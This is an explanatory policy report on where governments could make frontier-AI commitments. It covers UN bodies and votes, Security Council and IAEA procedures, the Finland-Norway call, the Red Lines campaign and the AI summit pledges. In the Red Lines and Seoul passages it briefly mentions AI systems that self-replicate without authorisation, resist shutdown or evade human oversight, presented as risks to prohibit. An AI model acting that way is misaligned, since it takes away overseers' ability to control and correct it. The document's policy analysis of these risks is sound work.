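# Where countries could make commitments on frontier AI: the United Nations, smaller groups of states and trade agreements

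## What a commitment on frontier AI is and what makes it binding

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems that companies build on them. A handful of companies in a few countries develop these models, but people almost anywhere can use them or suffer from their misuse. Governments therefore have reason to want commitments from one another, meaning promises between states about how developers test such models, when they may release them and whom they must tell when something goes wrong. States can make these commitments in the United Nations, in a small group of like-minded countries or in a trade agreement. The choice affects which countries take part, whether anyone can check that they comply and what happens if they break their promises.

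### Why governments want promises from one another

Harm from frontier AI may cross borders. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) pointed to models that could help someone design dangerous chemicals or find weaknesses in the software of critical infrastructure. People in other countries can use such a model, and an accident with it can do damage far from the developer. Ho and colleagues inferred that national regulation may fail to manage the risks even inside the regulating state. A government can hold its own developers to strict rules and still face the effects of a model that a foreign company released without testing.

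Competition also gives states a reason to make commitments together. A state that makes its developers wait for safety tests bears the delay alone, while every country enjoys the added safety. Ho and colleagues noted that opponents of AI regulation already argue from national competitiveness, and that the pressure may grow as the technology improves. A mutual promise changes these incentives, because each government restrains its companies on the understanding that the others will do the same. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, reports both arguments and adds that the supply chain for AI hardware is global, so checking compliance will probably take cooperation too. The supply chain point is more about how to enforce a rule than whether to have one.

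States may still not agree. Rivalry makes a promise valuable, but it also tempts states to break it, and a government that suspects the others of cheating has a reason not to sign. Ho and colleagues expected adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides to be very difficult, although they thought the great powers might share an interest in the safety of advanced systems.

### Three kinds of venue

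A venue is a body, negotiation or agreement in which states can make commitments to one another. A multilateral venue, such as the United Nations, is open in principle to all states. It can include every country that has or may later have a frontier developer, but its texts have to suit governments with very different interests. A plurilateral venue is a limited group of states that choose to take part. It can usually agree on more, and faster, but its commitments do not apply to countries outside the group.

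In a trade agreement, states give one another access to their markets, and a promise on AI would appear alongside promises on tariffs and services. A trade agreement may have two parties or more than a hundred, so it overlaps with the other two kinds. It deserves separate treatment because a country that breaks its promise on AI may lose trade benefits that it values for reasons unrelated to AI.

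### Binding, precise, checkable and enforceable

The strength of an agreement has at least four parts, and in practice the same agreement can be strong in some and weak in others.

The legal status of a text depends on what the states intended, not on its title. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which sets out the standard rules on the subject, defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, "whatever its particular designation". An accord or a memorandum can therefore be a treaty, and a formal declaration signed by presidents may not be one. A commitment is binding if it is an obligation under international law, even if no one can enforce it. Article 26 of the convention requires the parties to perform every treaty in force in good faith, whether or not they would face a penalty for failing to do so.

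How precise a commitment is doesn't determine whether it is binding. The Food Aid Convention of 1999, reproduced in the United Nations handbook on the final clauses of treaties, set an amount for each donor, such as 2.5 million tonnes of wheat equivalent for the United States and 420,000 for Canada. Many treaties instead contain best-endeavour clauses, which oblige a party only to try or to cooperate. These clauses are also binding, but another party could hardly ever prove a breach.

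Verification is how one party finds out whether another is keeping its commitment. Even a precise commitment can be hard to verify. For example, a ban on training models above a certain size leaves little doubt about what it prohibits, but a foreign government cannot easily see what runs inside a data centre.

Enforcement, finally, is what other parties or a designated body may do to a party that breaks its commitment. The Paris Agreement on climate change (2015) shows that a binding agreement can contain little enforcement. Each party has a legal duty to submit a national climate plan and renew it every five years. But the agreement requires its compliance committee to be non-punitive, so a government that misses the deadline can expect little more than criticism.

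### A non-binding text with real consequences

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. The *Mandate of the Financial Action Task Force* (2019) creates no legal rights or obligations (paragraph 48), but the FATF's members (36 jurisdictions and two regional organisations in 2019) commit to implement its recommendations in full and to undergo peer reviews, which the FATF publishes. The reviewers assess whether a country has the right laws and whether those laws work.

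Countries that do badly can end up on one of two lists. For those on the "black list", the FATF's *High-Risk Jurisdictions subject to a Call for Action* (2025) urges all jurisdictions to apply extra checks and, in the worst cases, countermeasures. The list held three countries in October 2026, according to *International cooperation*, a summary by Finland's financial supervisor (Finanssivalvonta, 2026). The FATF asked for countermeasures against North Korea and Iran and for extra checks on dealings with Myanmar. For North Korea, the countermeasures include ending correspondent relationships, through which banks make payments for one another across borders. The milder "grey list" names countries that have agreed to repair their systems by set dates, and the FATF does not require extra checks on them.

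Grey-listing still reduces the money flowing into a country. Verastegui Lira (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, combined data on bank transactions, capital flows and foreign exchange, and estimated that grey-listing cuts banking and capital inflows by 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP. A second method, which compares flows just before and just after the FATF announces its decisions, gave a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. Countries that left the list recovered only 40 to 70 percent of the loss. Firms may adjust while the FATF is still evaluating a country, so the change at listing could understate the full effect.

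The FATF's lists work through banks and national law. *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (National Law Review, 2026) explains that American banks consider these classifications when they assess risk, but their legal duties come from US statutes, regulations and sanctions. A bank that fears trouble with its own regulator has a reason to be careful with a listed country, and that caution affects the country's government.

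Côte d'Ivoire was on the FATF's grey list from October 2024 until 30 October 2026. During that time it strengthened bank supervision, improved access to information on company ownership and increased prosecutions, according to allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026). Iran, by contrast, has left most of its 2016 action plan undone, according to the FATF's account as relayed by Finanssivalvonta. This kind of pressure seems to work on governments that want foreign banks' business and have a realistic way of getting it back.

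Ho and colleagues name the FATF among the precedents for a possible international body on AI standards. The FATF's lists harm the countries on them because thousands of banks have their own reasons to act on those lists, but it is not obvious which companies would act on similar lists for AI.

### How a treaty takes effect and reaches a company

After negotiators settle a treaty's text, a representative of the state signs it. In most modern multilateral treaties, the signature does not yet bind the state to the terms but indicates, according to the United Nations handbook, that the state intends to consent later. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, however, a signatory must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it will not join. The handbook refers here to notices that the United States and Israel sent about the International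 Criminal Court.

Ratification is the formal act by which a state consents to be bound by a treaty, often after a vote in its legislature. A state that did not sign in time can usually accede instead, with the same legal effect. When ratifying or acceding, a state may also attach a reservation, which excludes or changes a provision for that state alone, unless the treaty forbids the reservation or it conflicts with the treaty's object and purpose. Reservations can remove much of what a state would otherwise be bound to do. According to Finanssivalvonta, the FATF considers several of Iran's reservations to the UN conventions on organised crime and terrorist financing overly broad, and will not consider suspending countermeasures until Iran ratifies the conventions in line with FATF standards.

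Even a ratified treaty does not take effect until it meets the condition set in its text, often a certain number of ratifications. If the treaty sets no such condition, Article 24 of the Vienna Convention requires the consent of all the negotiating states. If a frontier AI treaty needed ratification by both the United States and China, either could block it from taking effect. A treaty that needed any ten ratifications could take effect without any country that has a frontier developer.

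A treaty in force binds only the states that are party to it, so it does not directly bind the company that trains a model. Courts in some countries can apply a ratified treaty directly, but a duty to have models tested also needs an agency, a procedure and a penalty, which legislation has to supply. According to the United Nations handbook, the interval between signature and ratification gives states time to enact the necessary laws before they take on the international obligation. A state that ratifies and then fails to legislate breaks the treaty even if none of its companies has broken any law, and Article 27 of the Vienna Convention bars it from citing its domestic law as an excuse.

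### Rules that already bind developers

The European Union has the kind of law needed. Its AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models and adds heavier ones for models with "systemic risk", which it identifies mainly by the amount of computation used to train them. The threshold is 10^25 floating-point operations, or single arithmetic steps. The European Commission cited an estimate that training a model with that much computation cost tens of millions of euros. Providers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

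*Article 101* of the act, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, lets the Commission fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of 20 billion euros could therefore be fined up to 600 million. The grounds include breaking the act's substantive rules, supplying misleading information and refusing the Commission access to a model it wants to evaluate, and the provider must have acted intentionally or negligently. The provider has a right to be heard before it is fined, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

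In the United States, the binding rules for frontier developers come from the states. California enacted such a law in 2025, a year after its governor vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047.

These laws bind companies, and the legislature that passed them can change them, so they are not commitments in the sense used here. In 2026, for example, the EU amended the AI Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus without needing any other country's consent. A commitment to other states would limit that freedom, so governments may hesitate to make one even when it covers only what their own laws already require.

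### The sample commitment

Venues are hard to compare while each one deals with a different promise. The sample commitment is an invented text that holds the promise constant. It is not any government's proposal. It has three clauses:

1. An independent evaluator examines every model whose training took more than 10^26 operations before the developer releases it.
2. Governments report serious incidents to the other parties within 72 hours.
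3. If the evaluation has not taken place, the release stops.

The threshold of 10^26 operations is ten times the EU's. It matches the figure in the Biden administration's executive order on AI and in SB 1047, while the treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed mostly set lower thresholds, from 10^21 to 10^25. Computation is an attractive measure because it is a physical resource that outsiders can detect and count, but a fixed threshold quickly becomes outdated. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, in about two years a developer could achieve with 10^25 operations what now takes 10^26, and stay below the threshold. Some of the proposals therefore provide for regular revision, in one case at a yearly meeting of the parties. A treaty that needed new ratifications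 for each change could not keep up.

The first clause requires an evaluation but not a good result. Evaluation methods are immature. Scholefield and colleagues note that small changes in a test's wording can shift a model's score considerably, and they quote the UK's AI Security Institute as saying that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. Governments can more easily establish that a test took place than agree on what its outcome means. But a developer could release a model after alarming results without breaching the commitment. It also does not cover models that a company uses only internally.

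The 72-hour clause sets an exact deadline but does not define a serious incident or specify when the 72 hours begin. It also depends on domestic law that requires companies to tell their government about incidents, since most will come to light inside a company.

Five questions bring out how the sample commitment would fare in a given venue:

- Whom does it bind? The answer depends on which states belong to the venue, and above all on whether those with frontier developers do.
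- What does it cover? A venue's mandate may exclude military systems, for example, or reach only goods and services that cross a border.
- Who checks? It may be an international body, the other parties, a national agency or nobody.
- What follows a breach? The possibilities run from public criticism to the loss of trade benefits.
- How does a party leave? If it can go at short notice, it can escape the promise just when keeping it becomes expensive.

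## The United Nations

The United Nations (UN) has 193 member states, including every country with a frontier developer. If all of them accepted a commitment, a company could not escape it by moving to another country. In 2025 the UN set up two bodies for AI, a scientific panel and an annual meeting called the Global Dialogue, but neither can make rules. The UN Security Council can impose obligations on every member, but the United States and China can each veto this, and they disagree on whether the UN should govern AI at all.

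### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

In 2024 the UN General Assembly, where each member state has one vote, decided to create a panel and a dialogue as part of a statement of aims called the Global Digital Compact. *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), or resolution 79/325, established both bodies and set out how they would work. The General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 26 August 2025.

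The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. They must disclose conflicts of interest, and no more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. The panel's annual summary of existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel can report that a certain kind of model is dangerous but is not supposed to tell governments what to do about it. The resolution gives the panel no right to test models or demand data from developers, so it depends on what others choose to publish. In July 2026 the panel warned that policymakers might not get the evidence they need until it is too late to act (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*).

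The Global Dialogue brings together governments, companies, researchers and civil society for up to two days a year. Safe and trustworthy AI is on its agenda, along with human rights, open-source models and the gap in skills and computing power between rich and poor countries. Two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, write a summary of each meeting. States do not have to approve that summary, so it does not bind them. The co-chairs of the 2027 meeting will also consult governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities, which will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact. The Assembly may decide during that review, in the session that opens in September 2027, whether the panel and the Dialogue continue.

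The resolution limits both bodies to non-military AI. Secretary-General António Guterres pointed out the difficulty with this when he opened the first Dialogue, saying that the same models and chips have moved onto the battlefield (Donmez, 2026). The UN discusses AI weapons separately. Governments have postponed discussing how to regulate them until 2028, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026).

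The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states attended, according to *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post by three legal scholars on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law. The scholars looked for a shared idea of the problem in the participants' statements. They did not find one in human rights, which the European Union and Australia put at the centre but the main bloc of developing countries did not mention. The statements also contained little about where governments should deal with AI development that threatens peace or security. Universal access to AI technology was the recurring theme, and the scholars thought the UN could produce some commitments on it.

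### Why talks on binding rules have stalled

The United States did not ask for a vote on the resolution in August 2025, but six months later it opposed the panel. On 12 February 2026 the Assembly had to appoint the 40 people whom the Secretary-General had recommended. The United States asked for a recorded vote and lost it by 117 to 2. Only Paraguay voted with it, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members cast no vote. (Ukraine supported the panel but objected to its Russian member.)

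The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports that the American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. AP identified her as Lauren Lovelace of the US mission and reported that, in the same speech, she said the United States would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and would work with like-minded nations instead. Narrowing the UN's mandate would therefore not be enough to win American support, because the United States also distrusts the other governments that would write the rules. In Shenzhen, President Trump also rejected global rules.

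This is a recent position. *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (Mishra, 2024) reports that the United States led the drafting of a resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, which the Assembly adopted without a vote in March 2024.

China wants the UN at the centre of AI governance. When the Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on AI later in 2024, with American support, China's ambassador Fu Cong called the UN "the most representative and most inclusive international forum", according to Oneindia's *UN Adopts Resolution with China and US Support*. The two countries disagreed openly at a Security Council meeting in September 2026. *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026), from the Russian technology outlet CNews, reports that the American representative firmly opposed global governance of AI, while China called for restrictions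 and close cooperation on safety. Fu said the opposing view would help certain major powers keep their technological lead through monopoly. China's position has required little of it so far, because the United States blocks UN rules and China has not offered foreign evaluators access to its developers in any of these statements.

Most developing countries have another priority. Uruguay, speaking in February for the Group of 77 (the main bloc of developing countries) and China, called for developing countries to be fairly included in shaping AI governance, and said that the technology could improve public services and widen access to education and health. A country with few data centres or engineers gains little in the short run from a rule that delays the release of a model in California. Its government might still accept such a rule, but probably in exchange for access to models, training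 or money. The UN is considering an AI fund, though Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, told reporters in July that it was too early to discuss figures, according to Donmez.

In the most recent vote, on 24 November 2026, the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and development questions and includes every member state, approved a Russian draft resolution supporting the panel and the Dialogue. 72news.ru reports 79 votes in favour, including those of Brazil, India and China, 57 against and 42 abstentions. North Korea, Belarus, Burkina Faso and Nicaragua co-sponsored the text. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which relies on the UN's press release, puts the abstentions at 47, but it also gives 47 for a trade resolution from the same committee session, so 42 is more likely to be right. The draft still needed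 a plenary vote of the Assembly, due in December.

The Russian text, which would not be binding, affirms the UN's central role in discussing non-military AI, calls for wider access for developing countries and warns against a monopoly by a handful of companies and states. According to EconoTimes, the United States complained that the text favoured particular technologies and approaches. Ireland, on behalf of the European Union, objected that the draft was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the substantive discussions had begun. Canada, which also spoke for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. Zambia abstained because poor countries had no secured funding to take part in the second Dialogue.

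Not all of the 57 states that voted against the draft oppose the UN's role. Norway voted against it only two months after its prime minister had called for a new UN institution on AI. Some of these governments probably objected more to Russia steering the process than to the process itself. But in 2025 the Assembly created the panel and the Dialogue without a vote, and a year later its members could not agree on a non-binding text supporting them. A binding text would need far more agreement. Baerbock said in Geneva that agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible", and Tomas Lamanauskas, deputy head of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, considered binding global frameworks essentially unachievable in the current political climate, as Stokel-Walker reported.

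### The Finland-Norway call and the Red Lines campaign

On 21 September 2026 Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Hindustan Times (2026) reported that the statement has 22 signatories. They include the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany, Singapore, Spain and South Africa and the president of the European Commission, as well as leaders from the United Arab Emirates, Türkiye, Kenya and Kazakhstan. The United States, China, Britain and France, all permanent members of the Security Council, are not signatories. Most frontier developers have their headquarters in the United States or China.

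The signatories ask companies for mandatory testing before deployment and for independent evaluations, with enough access for evaluators to judge the risks. They ask governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. These requests resemble the first two clauses of the sample commitment. The signatories also want UN members to consider creating an institution to write standards, help verify compliance and convene governments whenever a system reaches a certain level of capability. Guterres welcomed the idea.

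A threshold based on capability would catch a dangerous model that took little computation to train, which the sample commitment's threshold of 10^26 operations would miss. But someone has to test a model to know whether it has crossed a capability threshold, and the call leaves the thresholds to later negotiation. It also asks for an institution that convenes governments, which is much weaker than one that can halt a release. As Hindustan Times pointed out, the call creates neither an agency nor a testing regime.

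A year earlier, scientists, former politicians and company employees had asked for something stricter. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), which the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society manage, urges governments to agree by the end of 2026 on prohibitions "with robust enforcement mechanisms". It now has more than 300 signatories, including the chief scientist of OpenAI and the chief information security officer of Anthropic. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign at the launch, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*, which predicted that American opposition would limit the call's effect.

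The campaign does not endorse particular prohibitions, but its examples include bans on AI systems that copy or significantly improve themselves without human authorisation, and on systems that nobody can shut down once people lose control of them. Its organisers proposed a route through the UN. The scientific panel would publish a brief on clear, verifiable red lines, the Geneva Dialogue would record a set of them in an outcome document, and the Assembly could pass a resolution inviting negotiations by the end of 2026. Ministers from willing countries could also launch negotiations with a statement.

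Even under this plan, governments would only have begun negotiating by the call's deadline for an agreement. The plan also depended on a two-day meeting achieving a lot, although the meeting's mandate provides only for a co-chairs' summary. At the start of December 2026, no agreement was in sight. The organisers can point to other progress, such as contacts with diplomats from more than twenty countries and workshops where the same six areas of risk kept coming up, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. That may help future negotiators decide what to discuss, but it does not make the United States any more likely to join them.

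### What the Assembly and the Security Council can impose

No state has a veto in the General Assembly. A resolution needs a simple majority, or two-thirds on important questions, which is how 117 states were able to appoint the panel over American objections. The Assembly sets the UN's budget and can create bodies within the organisation, but Articles 10 to 14 of the UN Charter only allow it to discuss issues and make recommendations to states. Even if it adopted the sample commitment in full, an American or Chinese company could release an untested model without its government breaking any international obligation.

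The Assembly can also adopt the text of a treaty and open it for signature. It did this in 1996 for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, after India had blocked the text in a smaller negotiating body. But that treaty takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it, and thirty years later several of them, including the United States and China, still have not. The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons needed only 50 ratifications, from any states, and took effect in 2021 with no nuclear-armed state among its parties. A frontier AI treaty would also have to either wait for the countries that matter most or take effect without them.

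The Security Council can bind states that have not agreed to anything. It has five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten others that the Assembly elects for two years. To impose a measure, it proceeds as follows:

1. The Council puts the matter on its agenda. This is a procedural decision, which takes any nine votes, so a permanent member cannot veto it.
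2. It determines under Article 39 of the Charter that a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression exists. Here a single vote against by a permanent member defeats the resolution, even if the other fourteen members support it. An abstention does not.
3. It chooses the measures. Article 41 covers sanctions, such as a ban on trade, and Article 42 covers military force. The veto applies again, although the Council usually settles both points in one resolution.
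4. Member states carry out the measures, as Article 25 obliges them to do. A permanent member cannot veto at this stage, but it can simply fail to comply and then veto any penalty.

The Security Council held an open debate on AI in September 2025, according to the United Nations' *La inteligencia artificial y la paz y la seguridad internacionales* (2025). EconoTimes reported that a Microsoft executive told the Council in November 2026 that the median time between the discovery of a security weakness and a working attack had fallen below 24 hours. The Council could plausibly decide that a model capable of large cyberattacks threatens the peace, since the Charter leaves that judgement to the Council's members.

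The Security Council could even use this power to make general rules, as it did in resolution 1540 of 2004, which required every state to pass laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of the hands of terrorists and other non-state groups. All fifteen Council members voted for the resolution, and it bound every UN member immediately, without signatures or ratifications. A similar resolution could require every government to have frontier models tested before release. This would be the fastest route, but all five permanent members would have to consent, and the United States has ruled out much weaker measures.

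Enforcement against a permanent member is harder still. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on sanctions. If an American developer released a model without the required evaluation, the United States could veto any penalty against itself, and China could do the same for a Chinese developer. A permanent member can also veto penalties against a friendly country. Since 2022 the Assembly has had to meet within ten working days of any veto to debate it, which may embarrass the state that cast it but does not overturn the veto.

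A veto can end verification as well. For years a panel of experts monitored how well states were applying the UN's sanctions on North Korea. Its mandate needed regular renewal, which Russia vetoed in March 2024. The panel no longer exists, though the sanctions are still binding. Eleven countries, led by the United States, Japan and South Korea, later set up their own monitoring team outside the UN.

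### How the Atomic Energy Agency refers a breach

People who want a UN institution for AI often take the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as their model. The Red Lines organisers use it as the model for an impartial body that would verify that AI systems respect the agreed limits. There are also more detailed designs for an international AI agency. The IAEA inspects nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons, and Article XII of its statute sets out what happens when inspectors find a breach.

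The inspectors report to the agency's director general, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, a group of 35 member states. If the Board finds that the state has not complied, it calls on that state to correct the breach and reports it to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. It may also cut off the agency's technical assistance to the state and suspend its rights as a member. The Board decides most questions by majority, so no single government can block a finding or stop the Board from reporting it to the UN. A veto is possible only when the Security Council considers sanctions.

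The procedure worked in Iran's case. The Board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and reported it to the Council in February 2006, and the Council imposed its first sanctions that December. In June 2011 the Board also reported Syria over a suspected secret reactor, but Russia and China had voted against the referral, and the Council never acted on it. The Board's finding remained on record, and other governments could use it to justify their own measures.

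The Security Council has once arranged for sanctions to return despite a veto. When it lifted sanctions on Iran under the 2015 nuclear deal, it decided that they would return automatically if a participant in the deal complained and the Council did not vote to keep them lifted. A permanent member could therefore veto continued relief but not the return of the sanctions. Britain, France and Germany used this clause in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later, although Russia and China called the step invalid. Permanent members can therefore agree in advance to give up their veto in a particular case, although in this case the sanctions applied to another country and not to them.

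The same problem limits the IAEA as a model for AI. The Security Council's five permanent members are also the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires only the other parties to accept inspections. The five let inspectors into some civilian sites voluntarily, but the IAEA has not had to inspect them in the way an AI agency would. An AI agency would do most of its work in the United States and China, and a report of a serious breach by either would go to the Security Council, where that country has a veto.

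### The case for the UN

For many countries, the UN is the only forum for discussing AI where they have a seat. A UN advisory body found that 118 of the 193 member states, mostly in the Global South, had no representation in seven major initiatives on AI governance (Mills, 2026, *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules*). The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* emphasizes that the Dialogue gives every country a seat at the table for the first time. Including the unrepresented countries is partly a matter of fairness, because their people will live with the effects of frontier models that they had no say in.

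The UN's wide membership also has practical advantages. Developers can build data centres in new countries, and a government that had no part in writing a rule has less reason to enforce it. A small group of states would have to recruit such governments one by one, probably after the investment had already given them a reason to refuse. Incidents can also happen in countries that have no developers. If a model helps someone attack a hospital in a country outside the group, the group may hear about it late or not at all.

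The UN also includes China, which generally does not belong to US-led groups of like-minded states. China has repeatedly said it wants AI rules set through the UN. Other governments could use those statements, even though they may be tactical, to ask China for something specific, such as advance notice of large training runs. China would probably accept an evaluator from a UN agency more readily than one from a US-led group.

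The American objection also has some basis. Each state has one vote in the Assembly, however it treats its own citizens, and North Korea co-sponsored the November draft. A government that leads in AI has more to lose than others if the majority writes rules to slow it down. But the Assembly cannot impose such rules, and the United States can veto them in the Security Council. For now, it stands to lose only influence over the terms of the debate, and it may lose more of that influence by staying away.

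The organisers of the Red Lines campaign point out that states agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention during the Cold War, despite deep mistrust. But both superpowers wanted those treaties, and currently only one of the two leading AI powers says it wants a global agreement. American policy on AI at the UN changed completely between 2024 and 2026 and could change again. If it does, governments would save time if they already had a forum, a scientific panel and some agreed vocabulary. Baerbock said in Geneva, "We would never be able to build this again", apparently meaning the UN itself. She also thought that groups of countries could move ahead without waiting for all 193 member states, as they have on climate change.

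Countries can also make progress without a treaty by agreeing on technical standards. In March 2025 the ITU adopted a recommendation, F.748.44, which its backers describe as the first international standard for benchmarking foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build other systems. Stokel-Walker reported that an initiative to turn it into a working test system, led by the state-backed China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, began in Geneva in July 2026. Governments that used the same tests could trust one another's results more easily. But whoever writes the benchmarks influences which models count as safe, and a Chinese-led effort is unlikely to reassure an American government that already fears authoritarian influence over the UN.

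### The sample commitment in the UN

Governments could adopt the sample commitment in three forms, and the answers to the five questions differ a great deal between them.

| | Assembly resolution | UN treaty | Security Council decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | No state | The states that ratify it | All 193 members |
| What does it cover? | Whatever a majority supports | Whatever the parties agree on, possibly including military AI | Whatever the Council treats as a threat to the peace |
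| Who checks? | Nobody, unless states volunteer reports | An agency, if the treaty creates one | Experts, as long as no permanent member vetoes their mandate |
| What follows a breach? | Criticism | What the treaty provides, but UN sanctions need the Council | Sanctions, unless a permanent member vetoes them |
| How does a party leave? | It has nothing to leave | On the terms of the treaty | It cannot, because only the Council can end the measure |

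The General Assembly could pass the commitment within a single session, and the vote would at least show which governments accept the principle. A Security Council decision is formally the strongest option, but the states most able to break it would also decide whether a breach had consequences. In practice, a serious commitment would have to be a treaty, and the United States is not willing to negotiate one at the UN. States could also leave fairly easily if the treaty copied the withdrawal clause of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets a party withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon three years later.

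The third clause, which bars a release without a prior evaluation, would be the hardest to keep in any negotiation. Each government would have to enforce it against its own developers, and a treaty agency could only report a government that failed to do so. If the release were in the United States or China, the report would probably lead to no further action.

Independent evaluation is a little more realistic if the parties let each country use its own evaluators, who follow a common method. Developers will resist handing their most valuable models to an international inspectorate, and their governments will worry about spies. National evaluators avoid much of this, but the other parties would have to trust results that they cannot repeat.

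The UN is best suited to the 72-hour report. The report asks a government only to share information, it is useful to countries without developers, and the Finland-Norway call already contains a version of it. There is also a nuclear precedent. After the reactor at Chernobyl exploded in April 1986, the Soviet Union was slow to tell its neighbours. By that September, states had adopted a convention at the IAEA that requires them to give immediate notice of an accident that could spread radiation across borders. The convention took effect in October, and all five permanent members have joined it, but it sets no penalty for a government that fails to report.

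## AI summits and voluntary pledges

Since 2023, governments have also met at AI summits, where the host country decides which governments and companies to invite. The texts they adopt are not binding, but companies can sign pledges themselves, while most treaties are open only to states. The summits have led many large developers to publish safety policies and several governments to set up institutes that test models. They have not produced agreed limits on risk, and each company still judges for itself whether it has kept its pledges.

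### What companies and governments promised in Seoul

The first summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, ended with a general declaration about the risks of frontier AI. The second, in Seoul in May 2024, produced more specific promises. Sixteen companies agreed to assess their models for potential harms, to set thresholds at which those harms would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not reduce (Hemmadi, *AI safety institutes form network*, 2024). They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI.

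Each company was to publish a safety framework before the next summit. The framework had to explain how the company would test a model before and during training, what its risk thresholds were, how it would keep risks below them and what it would do if it failed. In an extreme case, the company would not develop or deploy the model. This goes further than the sample commitment, because a company would also have to stop if an evaluation result was bad enough.

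But the companies set their own thresholds. They agreed to take advice from "trusted actors", including their home governments where appropriate, though nobody else had to approve the thresholds. A company could set one so high that it would never have to stop, or describe it so vaguely that nobody could tell whether a model had crossed it. The companies also kept a good deal of freedom over outside testing, promising to consider the results of external evaluations as appropriate and to explain how outsiders were involved, if at all.

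A day after the companies' pledge, 27 governments and the European Union issued the Seoul Ministerial Statement. They agreed to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which a frontier model would pose severe risks without safeguards. Their examples included a model that gives substantial help to a group trying to acquire chemical or biological weapons and a model that can evade human oversight. They hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in France. China took part in the Seoul meeting but did not sign the statement.

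With shared thresholds, governments could have compared companies by the same standard, and a company that moved its own threshold would have had to explain why it differed from other companies'. The French summit did not adopt shared thresholds, and no later summit has either.

### How Paris and New Delhi changed the subject

The French government broadened the agenda for its February 2025 summit, which it called the AI Action Summit. In the summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), governments commended the work done at Bletchley and Seoul but only "noted" the voluntary commitments made there, without renewing them or setting a new date for the thresholds. The statement covers only civil uses of AI. Safety remained one of its many aims, which also include making AI open, inclusive, ethical and sustainable.

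The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) contains the text that the leaders were going to adopt. EU governments received it three days before the summit, and the thresholds had already been dropped.

According to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025), 58 countries signed the declaration, including China, France and India. Aktuálně.cz's *USA a Británie na summitu v Paříži nepodepsaly deklaraci o umělé inteligenci* puts the number at 61. Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill reported for Reuters that the French presidency had said more countries might join in the hours after the event, which probably explains the difference.

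The United States and Britain declined to sign. The American government did not immediately explain why, but Vice President JD Vance used his speech to warn against rules that would stop developers from taking risks. Aktuálně.cz reported that he also offered other countries a partnership, on the understanding that the United States would keep its lead. A spokesperson for the British prime minister told Reuters that Britain signed only initiatives in its national interest. The British government added that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and contained too little about national security. A stricter text might have persuaded Britain to sign, but it would have made the United States even less willing to do so.

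The Indian government chose "impact" as the theme of the New Delhi summit in February 2026. The declaration concentrates on access to AI, skills and economic growth, and describes its initiatives as voluntary. More than 80 countries endorsed it, including the United States, Britain and China. At the summit, the head of the American delegation, Michael Kratsios, said his government totally rejected global governance of AI. The United States could still endorse the declaration because it committed American developers to very little.

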